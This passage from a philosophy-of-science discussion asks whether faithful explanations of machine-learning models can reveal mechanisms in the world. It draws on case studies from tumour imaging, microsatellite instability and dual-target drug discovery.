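The philosopher Juan Durán is a *reliabilist* about computers. He holds that people are justified in believing a computer's results if the process that produces them is usually right, even if nobody can follow it. A reliabilist could therefore reply that, for some knowledge, a model only needs to track the world, without sharing its structure. Oh and Jin agree about predictions, since someone can use either model to find out whether the staircase light is on. But they deny that reliability helps with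 claims about mechanisms, because a model that reliably predicts the light can still be wrong about the wiring.

The reliabilist could also apply the same test to the whole method of drawing explanations from models. If researchers tried the method on many systems whose workings they already knew, and it nearly always found the right mechanism, they would have some reason to trust it on a similar system they did not understand. This seems right, but their reason would be the method's record on the other systems, not the reliability of this model or the faithfulness of its explanation. Oh and Jin allow for evidence of this kind.

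Another way around the argument is to build a known causal structure into a model before training. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model may describe the world correctly. But the model's builders supplied that structure, so nobody discovered it by explaining the model.

Oh and Jin's first premise is easier to dispute, because the conclusion depends on which outcomes people compare. If the comparison covers only switch positions, the two models of the light are equally reliable. If it also covers cutting a wire, the counting model either makes no prediction or needs extra parts. A model that correctly predicted the results of many such interventions would be good evidence about the wiring, although other structures might still fit. Oh and Jin could answer that people must already know something about the light to choose the interventions, which is true, but scientists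 face the same difficulty with theories they write themselves. The argument is therefore most convincing when scientists train and test a model only on data collected without intervening, as many medical researchers do.

Oh and Jin accept that explaining models can still be useful to science, because a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest a how-possibly explanation of the phenomenon. They add that even a how-possibly explanation needs some support from elsewhere, such as an established theory or a possible experiment, because the feature the model relies on may be an accident of the training data.

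### Predictions for new experiments

Boge and Mosig propose a way to supply that support. They hold that any explanation of the world that scientists draw from a model should yield predictions for new experiments, and that these should be able to rule it out in favour of a rival. The requirement combines Douglas's demand for new predictions with Schupbach's contests between explanations. They find it largely put into practice in a procedure that Schuhmacher and colleagues published in 2022 under the name *falsifiable explanations*:

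1. Researchers do an experiment on a sample, such as photographing a slice of tissue.
2. They train a model on the data. Normally they would then only compare its outputs with the correct labels.
3. They apply a method that produces something people can interpret, such as a map of the parts of the image that mattered most.
4. They combine the map with what they know about the subject to form a hypothesis about the sample.
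5. They work out what a different experiment on the same sample, or on a similar one, should show if the hypothesis is right.
6. They do that experiment, and keep or reject the hypothesis accordingly.

The fifth step matters most because the researchers go back to the sample. If they only looked at the same image again, they could easily invent an explanation that fits the map. Once a hypothesis has passed its tests, they can also use it to improve the model.

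Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to tell whether an image of tissue contained a tumour. The network's maps highlighted regions that the researchers hypothesised were the tumours. A rival hypothesis was that the network had merely picked out bright pixels. The researchers stained the tissue with the dyes that pathologists normally use to find tumours, and the results agreed with the maps. As a further test, they could have cut out the highlighted regions and checked them for mutations.

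Boge and Mosig acknowledge that this experiment tested an explanation of the network's output, not an explanation of cancer. It also did not show whether the network relied on the tumour itself or on something that always accompanies a tumour, because the maps would have matched the stained regions in either case.

**Microsatellite instability.** The cells of some tumours cannot properly repair mistakes in copying their DNA. These mistakes build up in short repeated stretches called microsatellites, and some of the mistakes provoke the immune system. Doctors want to identify these tumours because they often respond to immunotherapy. Wagner and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise them from images of tissue and obtained eight maps of what it relied on. One map highlighted regions rich in mucus, which doctors already associated with this kind of tumour.

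The maps fitted the known mechanism but did not test it, because the researchers had used that mechanism to interpret the maps. Boge and Mosig note that a real test would have been possible if the maps had pointed to something the mechanism did not include. The researchers could then have proposed a new cause and looked for it in other samples.

**Drugs with two targets.** A drug usually works by attaching to a particular molecule in the body, its target. Some drugs act on two targets, which can be useful. Feldmann and colleagues wanted to know what makes a molecule do this. They trained models to recognise such molecules for one pair of targets, then tested the models on a different pair. The models typically did no better than guessing, so there seemed to be no general feature that makes a molecule act on two targets.

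To find features specific to each pair, they then trained a model, calculated Shapley values for the atoms and bonds in each molecule, and marked the ones that most often mattered. For one pair of targets, monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor, the marked atoms in some molecules formed caffeine. A few molecules containing caffeine acted on only one target, and the model got nearly all of these wrong, which also suggests it was relying on caffeine.

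The hypothesis was that the caffeine part of these molecules makes them act on both targets. This hypothesis is about chemistry, not just the model, and it applies beyond the molecules in the training data. Feldmann and colleagues searched earlier publications and found a 2008 study of a different group of caffeine-containing molecules that also acted on both targets.

Boge and Mosig think only this case of the three fully meets their standard. They conclude that the only reasonable explanation left is a connection between caffeine and acting on both targets. Douglas allows predictions about existing results, but a search for supporting studies is a weak test, because finding none would hardly have counted against the hypothesis. Some molecules also contain caffeine but act on only one target, which suggests that caffeine alone is not enough for acting on both.

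Boge and Mosig describe better tests that chemists could still do. They could alter the caffeine part of a molecule and see whether the molecule still acts on both targets. If that is too difficult, they could compare a large, varied group of molecules that contain caffeine with a similar group without it. If both groups acted on the two targets equally often, the hypothesis would be wrong, even if the Shapley values described the model faithfully.
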